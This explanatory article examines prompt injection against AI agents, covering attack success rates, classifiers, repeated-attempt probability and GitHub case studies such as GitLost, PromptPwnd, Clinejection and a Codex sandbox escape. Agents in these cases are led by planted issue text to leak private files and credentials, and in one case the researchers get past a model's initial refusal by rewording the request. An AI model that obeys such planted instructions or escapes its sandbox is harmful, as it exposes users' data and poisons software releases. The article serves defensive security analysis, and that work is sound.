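The margins of error of neighbouring models in the top four overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but Gemini 4 Carbon does seem more robust than Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which isn't on the list. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than other benchmarks' attacks do. A pipeline generates the attacks along with the test cases, so the rates appear to cover prepared attacks, not attacks that a person keeps revising.

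In OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about a ninth of PromptArmor's figure, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two companies used different tasks and attacks, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to compare rates from different tests. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

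OpenAI also tested direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks generated by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find successful attacks, worked against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Sol shows a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives its failure rates as 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. The indirect figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. It may be lower than 3.77% only because the tests changed. An agent that reads outsiders' text should be judged on the indirect figure.

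Adaptive attackers are harder to stop, and Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that they could defeat most published defences. Results in later tests have been mixed and depend heavily on the task. In June 2026, Anthropic tested coding agents against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card.

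Agents that operate a computer through its screen have done much worse, so a company can't use a model's coding score to predict how safely it will browse the web. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

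A model that scores well on tests of planted instructions can still have related weaknesses that the tests don't measure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An attacker may be able to exploit this by claiming that the security team has already approved a request.

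### What classifiers add

Developers often add classifiers, separate models that flag text or actions that look dangerous. An input classifier checks a document before the agent reads it and can remove it or attach a warning. An output classifier checks the agent's actions, such as sending a message or opening a web address, before they happen and can block them.

An input classifier can keep planted text out of the agent's context. However, it may have little information about the task, and "send the invoice to this address" could be a routine request in one ticket and an attempted theft in another. An output classifier checks the proposed action, so it may also catch accidental leaks that involve no planted text. It is much worse at catching leaks through the agent's choices, such as which of several harmless links the agent opens.

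VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface after 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards may include more than classifiers. The percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only a few scenarios.

A model and a classifier together could let through far fewer attacks than either alone if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, if the model obeys 0.5% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of attacks, only 0.025% would get through. But both are usually language models trained on similar text, so wording that gets past one may also get past the other, and an adaptive attacker will look for such wording.

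Classifiers also flag honest text. Suppose the example company's agent reads 10,000 documents a day, ten of which contain attacks, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will catch nine or ten attacks and flag about 100 honest documents. Someone has to review every flagged document, and may start approving them unread. A less sensitive classifier would flag fewer honest documents but miss more attacks. Anthropic faces the same trade-off with the classifiers that stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. It chose a wide safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests.

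### Why a low rate may not be low enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a success rate of 0.5% and 200 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
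| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any success in 200 independent attempts below 1%, a developer would need a model that attacks defeat no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. Showing that a model is that reliable would take a very large test. None of the 720 attacks in the August tests of Anthropic's auto mode succeeded, but if the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 attacks would still all fail about 6% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 200 new attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

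Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and each attack on the other half has a 1% chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds only 43% of the time, because every attempt on an immune task fails.

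The graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 shows this effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% long before the 200th. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so in about a fifth of cases all 200 attempts failed.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so the 50th attempt may be better than the first. Once some wording works, the attacker can also reuse it against other companies whose agents run the same model, so the number of attempts it took to find may no longer matter. But defenders who notice the failed attempts can block the attacker or fix the weakness. The 63% shows why a test with one attempt per case may be misleading, but because of these effects it can't serve as a forecast.

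### Is a low failure rate a real defence?

Willison objects to filters that catch 95% of attacks because an attacker will keep looking for the other 5%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quoted in August 2025, went further and said there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, is more moderate. It supports making models more robust but argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the surrounding system.

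The argument for relying partly on low attack success rates is that they reduce expected loss, which is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss from each success. Reducing the success rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces expected loss by 90% if the number of attempts and the loss from each success stay the same. Companies already accept this kind of risk from their staff, some of whom will click on a fraudulent link however much training they get. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compares the most effective attacks to social engineering (manipulating people). But the guidance also tells developers to limit the damage if the manipulation succeeds, so OpenAI isn't relying on low rates alone.

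The weakness in the expected-loss argument is that the attacker decides how many attempts to make. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs an average of 20 independent attempts to succeed once, and at 0.5% the average is 200. If each attempt is a free comment on a public repository, a script might post 200 in an afternoon. If each one requires a new customer account with a verified payment card, the lower rate could be enough to deter the attacker.

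The comparison between agents and people is also only partly convincing. An employee who receives 200 strange requests will probably tell someone, while an agent that starts each run with an empty context may treat every request as the first. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, whereas employees differ. In the agent's favour, software can record everything the agent reads, and a developer can fix a weakness in every copy at once.

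Willison's argument applies to the example company's original agent, which reads strangers' comments and can also read and publish private code. Anyone can attack it as often as they like, and the company can't take the code back once it is public. The company shouldn't run that agent, whether 5% of attacks succeed or 0.5%. The agent needs a restriction that holds even when an attack fools the model.

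The expected-loss argument holds for the company's public agent if that agent can only apply subject labels. If 0.5% of 1,000 hostile reports succeeded, the agent would apply about five wrong labels, which would take a few minutes to correct. The argument also holds for an assistant that drafts replies for one employee, provided that she checks each draft and the assistant can't send anything or load outside images and links.

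This reasoning fails if one successful attack can lead to many others. Cross describes tests in simulated environments where OpenAI's researchers found attacks that made agents copy the planted instructions into emails, files and Slack posts. If other agents read those copies, the loss from one successful attack depends on what all of the agents can do. A company that judges an agent low-risk should therefore also check which other agents read that agent's output.

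## What went wrong when GitHub agents could read private code and comment in public?

In May 2025, researchers got an AI agent to publish its user's salary in a public GitHub repository. In July 2026, another group got an agent to publish a file from a private repository. Both groups attacked accounts they had set up themselves, so neither case is evidence of a real theft. The cases differ mainly in who ran the agent. In the first, it ran in an application on the user's computer, and GitHub only answered its requests. In the second, it ran inside GitHub's own product, so GitHub had much more control over what the agent could read and where it could write.

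### The GitHub MCP demonstration

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes the first case. Invariant connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to GitHub's official MCP server. The GitHub account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects, and the agent could open all of them.

The researchers opened an issue containing planted instructions on the game's public repository. Then, acting as the user, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted instructions, looked through the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the game's repository. The pull request publicly revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

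By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A careful user could have caught the attack at the last step by reading the pull request before approving it. The earlier steps would have been harder to judge, because an agent investigating a bug report may have a good reason to open another repository.

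GitHub's server handled both the private read and the public write, so it could have blocked the write after the read, even though it had no way to determine where the text of the pull request came from. Invariant's argument that GitHub could not have solved this by patching its server, because the server's code had no bug, is therefore only partly convincing. However, a rule against writing publicly after a private read would have missed private text that reached the agent from another service, such as Slack, and would have blocked developers with a good reason to do both.

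Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session and enforcing the limit with software that checks every tool call. (Invariant develops such software.) If GitHub is the agent's only source, this satisfies both the secrecy rule and the integrity rule, because the agent writes only to the repository it reads. But if a library and the program that uses it are in separate repositories, an engineer could no longer ask the agent to fix both in one session. Because the check compares the repository named in each call, a search across a whole account would also need a separate rule.

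In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a narrower protection to its MCP server, a scan for credentials such as access tokens in tool calls involving public repositories. This is useful because credentials often have recognisable formats and can do great damage if they leak. However, the scan would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a salary looks like any other number.

### GitLost

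GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for starting jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. A developer describes a job, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions file. GitHub released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

Less than four weeks later, Levi, in *GitLost*, described how the security company Noma had attacked a workflow with this configuration:

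- The workflow started when a person or an automation assigned an issue to someone.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.
- It could reply with a comment on the issue, which was in a public repository.

The researchers' issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned it, and the workflow started. The agent fetched the README, the file that introduces a repository, from one public and one private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment.

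That one file, from a repository Noma owned, was the only private material that leaked. An attacker who could choose the README could presumably have chosen something more valuable that the agent could read.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the planted request at first, but Noma then found a wording that it obeyed.

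In SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi blamed a "mismatch between where the agent's permissions live and where its inputs come from". The agent's permissions covered the whole organisation, but its input came from a page where anyone can write. The agent posted its output to that same page, so the attacker could read it by reloading the page.

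### Declared writes and repository scope

GitHub had expected attacks of this kind. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. Much of the concern was about credentials on the build machine, but the product also has controls that apply to private text.

InfoQ (2026) reported that an agent in one of these workflows has read-only permission by default and runs in an isolated environment that the system discards afterwards. A firewall limits the agent's internet access. Its tool requests pass through a gateway, a separate program that the agent can't alter.

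The agent therefore can't post a comment itself. It submits a request, and a separate job with its own permissions posts the comment if the workflow's developer declared this type of action in advance. GitHub calls the declared actions "safe outputs". An agent limited to comments can't create a repository, so this design would have prevented the PixelLeak workaround, in which agents created public repositories to hold screenshots.

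The declaration didn't prevent GitLost, because the workflow's developer had declared comments as an allowed output. It limits what kind of thing the agent may write, but not which sources the text may draw on. The protections also don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) noted in November.

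Another setting limits which repositories the agent may read. A developer can choose the current repository, public repositories, a list of names or "all". The default, "all", covers only the repositories that the workflow's access token can open. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow without extra credentials can read its own repository and public ones. The developer has to add another token to let it read any other private repository.

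The default is therefore harmless until someone adds that token. "All" then includes every private repository the token covers. GitHub's instructions for creating the token offer "All repositories" as an option, and a developer who needs one extra repository may well choose it to save time.

### Integrity filtering

GitHub limits what the agent can write through safe outputs and what it can see through integrity filtering. The filtering is based on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub Next, the group within GitHub that started the project, explains why the company didn't rely on detecting malicious text. Attackers can rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields, and maintainers would have to keep adjusting how aggressively to filter.

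Each item gets one of five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has accepted, and code on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
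| Blocked | Content from users whom the developer has blocked |

The developer sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes everything below it before the agent sees the result. This is close to Biba's rule that a program may read only files at its own level or higher. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that rewrites code and "approved" for one that updates documentation. GitHub automatically applies a minimum of "approved" on public repositories.

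A fixed level for each author would be too rigid, so maintainers can promote or demote individual items. GitHub Next gives the order as follows:

1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on a list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to "approved".
3. If the item has an approval label, it rises to "approved".
4. If a maintainer has added an endorsing reaction, such as a thumbs-up, it rises to "approved".
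5. If a maintainer has added a disapproving reaction, its level can't exceed a cap, which is normally "none".
6. If the author is blocked, the item is blocked, whatever happened in the other steps.

Version 1.14.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* orders the checks differently. The gateway checks first for blocked authors, then for "refusal labels", which lower an item to "none", and only then for anything that would raise it. Unlike GitHub Next's procedure, this version includes refusal labels and omits reactions. In both procedures, blocking an author overrides everything else, and a single sign of disapproval overrides any number of approvals.

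### One outsider's issue

Suppose a stranger reports a crash in the example company's public repository, and an agent there has the default minimum of "approved".

| What has happened | Level of the issue | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no history in the project opens the issue | None | No |
| The author is instead an outside contributor | Unapproved | No |
| An engineer reads the issue and adds an approval label | Approved | Yes |
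| A second engineer adds a refusal label | None | No |
| The company blocks the author | Blocked | No |

Demoting an issue hides it from the agent only while the minimum is above "none". If the company lowers the minimum to "none" so that the agent can sort every new report, the agent can again see issues with a refusal label, because they are also at "none". The company can then hide such an issue only by blocking its author.

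The approval label works like the review in which an engineer takes on a stranger's bug report. But the specification promotes whatever carries the label, and on GitHub a label stays on an issue when its author edits the text. An engineer's approval could therefore cover text she has never read.

The other weakness is that an agent may be able to apply an approval label. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations includes "triaged" as an approval label. If the company also has a triage agent that applies this label, a stranger could get that agent to add it to an issue, and a more powerful agent would then treat the issue as approved. The company should leave approval labels off every agent's list of permitted labels.

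The levels are also crude in places. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, including a customer's complaint that an engineer pasted from a support ticket. GitHub Next also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will trust whatever the attacker writes.

Filtering also blocks honest strangers. Most people who report a bug for the first time have no history in the project, so the default hides the reports that a triage agent is there to read. GitHub Next suggests a minimum of "unapproved" for triage, which lets in regular contributors but still excludes newcomers. The gateway logs each item it removes, so a maintainer can see what the agent missed and adjust the minimum.

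### Would the default settings have let a stranger's issue through?

Under the defaults in GitHub's documentation, GitHub's tools would not have passed a stranger's issue to the agent, and the agent could not have read the private repository. According to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*, a workflow needs explicit authentication to read any private repository other than its own, so Noma's workflow must have overridden the second default.

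It is less clear how the issue got past the filter. Noma controlled the public repository, so the account that opened the issue may have belonged to the repository's owner or a member, which would have made the issue "approved" from the start. The developer may instead have lowered the filter's minimum level. Or the workflow may have copied the issue directly into the agent's prompt. GitHub Next describes the filter as covering GitHub's MCP server and command-line program, so text that arrives another way might not pass through it. The automation that assigned the issue wouldn't have raised the issue's level, since GitHub doesn't count an assignment as an endorsement.

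GitHub's documentation described an earlier safeguard, called lockdown, as keeping a token's private access out of workflows in public repositories. But GitHub turned it on automatically only if the developer had supplied the extra token in a particular setting, and developers could switch it off. It is unknown whether lockdown was active during Noma's test.

Expert Insights therefore has good reason to call the workflow misconfigured. Levi's point that an attacker needs no credentials or access applies to workflows that accept issues from strangers, and the documented default doesn't accept them.

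The word "misconfigured" can make the mistake sound more unusual than it is. A triage agent has to read newcomers' reports to be of much use, and an agent that explains crashes may need to read private code. A developer could add each kind of access for a sensible reason, perhaps months apart, without noticing that together they let strangers ask the agent for private files.

The default filter also doesn't stop insiders. If the example company makes an outside contractor a collaborator on its public repository, the contractor's comments would count as approved, even though the contractor can't open the private repository. If the agent can open it, the contractor can try the same attack even with every filter at its recommended setting.

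### Secrecy labels that couldn't stop a leak

GitHub had acknowledged this gap before Noma's disclosure. GitHub Next wrote that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the product tracked where private data came from but did not yet control where it went.

The design on which GitHub was building does contain the missing control. Every item has a secrecy label, which is a set of tags. Text from a private repository has a tag naming that repository, and public text has no tags. An agent that may read the private repository has its tag as well. The agent may write to a destination only if the destination has all of the agent's tags:

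Secrecy(agent) ⊆ Secrecy(destination)

A public comment has no tags, so an agent with the private repository's tag is not allowed to post one. This is the secrecy rule with tags in place of lists of people. As with the *-property, the software never has to inspect the text of the comment.

GitHub divides the work between two kinds of program. A guard attaches the tags, so it needs GitHub-specific logic to identify private repositories. A reference monitor then compares the sets without interpreting the tags. If GitHub later connects Jira or Slack, it can write a new guard without changing the monitor.

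GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from April, shows how this worked in practice. Each output channel has a list of the private data it will accept, and GitHub's instructions derive the list from what the agent may read:

| What the agent may read | What the output channel accepts |
|---|---|
| "All" or "public" | Anything |
| One named repository | Private data from that repository |
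| Every repository under one owner | Private data from any of that owner's repositories |

A developer who followed these instructions would always get a channel that accepted whatever the agent could read. The check could catch a configuration mismatch but not a leak, because the list didn't depend on who would see the output. If the example company let its agent read the private repository and comment on the public one, the comment channel would accept private code.

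The "all" setting let the channel accept data from any source. That was reasonable for an agent that could open only public repositories. But "all" was the default, so a developer who added a token for private repositories and changed nothing else would have had no secrecy check on those repositories.

The same documentation describes the gateway as enforcing secrecy labels, which seems to contradict GitHub Next. Probably the gateway did compare the labels, but the usual configuration left it nothing to block.

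### Private-to-public protection

To block a leak, the gateway also has to account for whether the destination is public. Section 10.9 of the gateway specification, version 1.15.0, provides for this. The evidence comes from GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change that lets developers opt out of two protections the specification already defined. GitHub merged it as pull request 45113 on 12 July 2026, six days after Noma's disclosure.

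One protection overrides the workflow's repository setting so that the agent can read only public repositories. It apparently applies when the workflow itself runs in a public repository. The other concerns "sink visibility", or whether outsiders can see the output channel, and appears to keep private data out of public channels. Either should have stopped GitLost, the first by keeping the private README out of the agent's context and the second by blocking the comment.

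A developer can opt out in two ways. Setting `private-to-public-flows` to "allow" turns off both protections for the whole workflow. GitHub's compiler rejects this in strict mode, which is meant for workflows that should not use risky settings. The developer can instead name individual MCP servers, which exempts only those servers and only from the sink-visibility check. Strict mode permits this.

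Some companies will have a good reason to opt out. For example, an agent that writes public release notes has to read about changes to private code. Opting out is a form of declassification, but it is much broader than an engineer's decision to publish a paragraph she has read, because it approves every future output in advance, including any influenced by a stranger's text. A company that opts out should have someone read each draft before publishing it.

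The code change calls the setting an opt-out and refers to "default sink-visibility enforcement", which implies that both protections are on unless a developer turns them off. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, GitHub made the product generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October. The July code is good evidence of what GitHub intended, but it doesn't establish that the defaults were the same in October.

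Even if they were, the protection seems to distinguish only between public and private, which is coarser than the secrecy rule. Suppose the example company had a second private repository that all 200 employees could read. An agent that copied the engineers' code into it would expose the code to 160 people with no right to see it, without making it public. To prevent that, GitHub would need to enforce the tags for individual repositories as well.

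### Conflicting reports of GitHub's response

Reports disagree about what GitHub did after the disclosure. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub didn't respond to questions from the news site The Register, and that its documentation didn't include a note Noma had proposed to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. But Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reported that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure.

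Both accounts could be accurate if The Next Web's came first. The July code change added a documentation section on private-to-public flows and their security implications. That may be the update Kiteworks meant, though it isn't quite the note Noma asked for.

The Next Web also reported that the flaw had no code fix, which is true of the model, but software outside the model can still keep private text out of a public comment. Kiteworks reported Noma's view that the underlying design flaw remained, and it does remain in workflows whose developers opt out of the new protections.

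Despite the timing, GitHub may not have made the July change in response to GitLost. The specification already contained the protections when GitHub added the opt-out, and GitHub Next had said earlier that it planned to control where private data could go. The disclosure may have sped up the work or had no effect on it.

A company that uses these workflows can check the gateway configuration in each compiled workflow. If `forcePublicRepos` is set to false, someone has turned off the protections, and the `sinkVisibilityExemptServers` list names any exempt servers. Files compiled before the change contain neither entry, so the company can draw conclusions from their absence only after recompiling old workflows.

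The example company's separate public agent avoids the problem as long as its workflow has no token for private repositories. The company can then lower the minimum to "none" so the agent can read and label every stranger's report.

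## What is different about agents in build pipelines?

An agent that can't open any private repository may still run on a machine that holds valuable passwords. This is common in build pipelines, the automated systems that test, package and release software. In a public project, a stranger's bug report can start an agent on such a machine. If the agent leaks a password for publishing releases, the stranger can release a new version of the software.

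### Events, runners and credentials

Continuous integration (CI) means merging code changes often and automatically building and testing each one. In GitHub Actions, a developer writes a workflow file that names an event, such as a new pull request, and lists the jobs to run when it happens. GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), besides the code, a runner may receive a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services. A release job, for example, needs credentials to log in to the site where it publishes the release.

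Outsiders can trigger many of these events in a public project. The table draws on Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, which sorts the events by whether the job they start can use the repository's stored credentials.

| Event | What causes it | Can the job use stored credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | An outsider proposes a code change | No |
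| `pull_request_target` | An outsider proposes a code change | Yes |
| `issues` | An outsider opens an issue | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | An outsider comments | Yes |
| `push` | Someone with write access changes the code | Yes |

The main danger used to be that a job with credentials would run an outsider's code. GitHub (2026) calls `pull_request_target` one of the most commonly misused events for this reason. Since June, GitHub's standard step for fetching code has blocked outsiders' proposed changes in such jobs unless the developer opts out. This doesn't protect a job that only reads the text of an issue. Such a job used to be fairly safe if the developer handled the text properly, but when an agent reads the text, the text alone may be enough for an attack.

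### Why the secrets are mostly credentials

The code in a public project isn't secret, so most of the private data on its runners is credentials. A credential is short, which makes it easy to leak, and it may keep working long after the job ends. A thief can also use it to act, such as by changing the software with a leaked publishing token, which turns a breach of the secrecy rule into a breach of the integrity rule.

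The changed software reaches people who have never seen the repository. Developers download packages from registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, and often update them automatically. A package can run a script as soon as someone installs it, so an attacker who controls one release can run code on thousands of computers.

Thieves already target build runners that have no agent. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports a campaign that used stolen tokens to spread to more than 1,800 repositories, where it collected build secrets and cloud credentials.

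### What decides how exposed a job is

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer ready-made steps for running their coding agents in GitHub Actions. By default, these steps run only if the person who triggered the event has write access to the repository. A developer can turn off this check with one setting, and must do so if the agent needs to sort bug reports from strangers. According to Wiz, Google's and GitHub's equivalents have no such check, so developers must add their own.

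The built-in checks have also had gaps. In January 2026, a researcher found that Anthropic's check approved any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that Anthropic ran the step in the repository that held the step's source code. An attacker could therefore have altered the step for every project that used it. Wiz counted over 12,000 public workflows that used it. Anthropic fixed the check within four days.

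A developer also has to know which text the agent will read. Many workflows paste an issue's title and body into the prompt, but leaving them out doesn't help if the agent fetches the issue anyway. The text may also change after the job starts. RyotaK showed that someone with a stolen token could edit a trusted person's issue before Claude fetched it. Anthropic's step now ignores issues and comments edited after the event that triggered the job.

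A job may be able to do more than the permissions listed in its workflow file suggest. The default Claude workflow listed read-only access to code, issues and pull requests, but it could also request an identity token (a signed statement of which workflow is running) and exchange it with Anthropic's server for a token with write access to all three. Other credentials appear only while the job runs, because steps that log in to cloud services often save them in files. Wiz found that models were very cautious with the usual build secrets but could miss these files, and got a Gemini model to print the contents of one in the job's log.

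If the agent can run commands, an attacker may be able to use any program on the runner. But removing command-line access isn't enough. Microsoft found that Anthropic had isolated Claude Code's shell commands but not its file-reading tool, which could still read the job's Anthropic key. In May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report, Anthropic blocked access to the files involved.

Anyone can read the logs of a public project's jobs. GitHub hides credentials it recognises, but Microsoft's test showed that a slightly altered one can get through. Some agents have a detailed logging mode that records the result of every tool call. In that mode, the contents of a secret file become public as soon as the agent opens it, even if the model identifies the secret and leaves it out of its output.

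### PromptPwnd

In early December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a pattern of flaws in workflows that use AI, as Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, reported at the time. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, gives Aikido's own account. Its most detailed example is the public repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where an agent sorted issues with this configuration:

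- The workflow put each issue's title and body into the prompt.
- The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues.
- The agent could run only four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited or commented on an issue.

Aikido tested a private copy of the repository with test credentials. A planted issue led the agent to write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue's text, which anyone could have read in the real repository. The short list of commands didn't prevent this because editing an issue publishes text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

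The test is good evidence that the attack works, but weaker evidence of how many projects are vulnerable. Aikido, which sells software that scans for such flaws, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them. Daelman also acknowledges that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable.

### Clinejection

On 21 December 2025, Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users, added a Claude agent to sort new GitHub issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, anyone with a GitHub account could start the Claude agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. Two months later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

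The job's GitHub token could edit issues and read the code but not change it, and the job held no publishing credentials. A reviewer who looked at this job alone might have decided that an attacker could steal little besides an Anthropic key.

The job did share a cache with the release jobs. Each runner starts almost empty, and downloading the same libraries every time is slow, so GitHub lets jobs save files for later jobs to reuse. At the time, any job running on the main branch could write to that branch's cache, even if its workflow never mentioned caching. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, described the resulting route in *Clinejection*:

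1. An outsider's issue gets the agent to run commands in the sorting job.
2. Those commands put altered libraries in the shared cache.
3. The nightly job, which publishes a test version of Cline, loads the altered libraries and runs them.
4. The altered code reads the nightly job's publishing tokens.

The tokens for the nightly release could also publish the normal one, because two of the marketplaces Cline used tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm both releases were the same package. The integrity rule would have forbidden step 2, because strangers have no right to write files that a release job will run.

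Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and got no response, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked the management page, which showed no active tokens, and thought they had finished. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish Cline 2.3.0, whose only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

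The unauthorised release certainly happened, but it is still unclear how the thief got the token. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that ran between 31 January and 3 February. He thought the sorting agent was the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it, so the agent's involvement is only likely.

Cline stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones. It now tests whether credentials still work after it revokes them. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

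### The Codex issue labeler

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a similar route through the repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An agent there suggested labels for new issues. Any user could start it, and its prompt included the issue's title and body.

This agent had more protection than Cline's. Its environment didn't contain the GitHub tokens, and a sandbox limited its access to files, other processes and the network. But in tests by Depi, the researchers' company, the agent's commands escaped the sandbox and read the tokens from the memory of the program running the job. An attacker could then again use the cache to reach a package that developers download millions of times a month.

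Worty and Madder say they gained control of OpenAI's publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious. Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, with a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's public configuration uses. Nobody published an altered version of Codex, and GitHub had restricted caches by then. Clinejection is therefore still the better evidence of real harm, but the Codex tests are a reason to keep credentials off the agent's machine entirely where possible.

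OpenAI replaced the agent with a single call to a model that has no tools for running commands. Choosing a label only requires reading some text and returning a few words, so OpenAI probably lost little by making the change.

### Credentials outside the agent's container

In March 2026, GitHub published a well-documented security architecture for Agentic Workflows that tries to fix these problems. In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, everything runs in one trust domain, so an agent may be able to read keys meant for other programs. GitHub instead runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment with a restricted view of the machine's files and network.

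The agent sends each request for its language model to a proxy in a separate container, which adds the API key and forwards the request. The MCP gateway holds the credentials for other tools in the same way. The agent can therefore use these services without being able to read the credentials, so planted text can't make it publish them. This would have prevented the leak in the Gemini CLI test. An attacker could still get the agent to misuse the services while it runs.

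The separation is harder to maintain for coding agents, which need the compilers and other programs installed on the runner. GitHub lets the agent read the runner's files but not change them, and hides selected folders behind empty ones. This works only if the hidden folders include every place an earlier step might have saved a credential, and Wiz's examples suggest such places are easy to miss.

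### Firewalls and separate jobs

In March, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted connections to the internet, so a program that found a credential could send it anywhere. Agentic Workflows already had a firewall, and GitHub planned a second one for hosted runners generally. It would sit outside the virtual machine so that an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't change it. By the summer, the second firewall was in technical preview and logged outgoing traffic, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

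A firewall can block a direct upload to an attacker's server, but it could not have blocked the Gemini CLI leak, because the keys went into a GitHub issue and the job needed access to GitHub.

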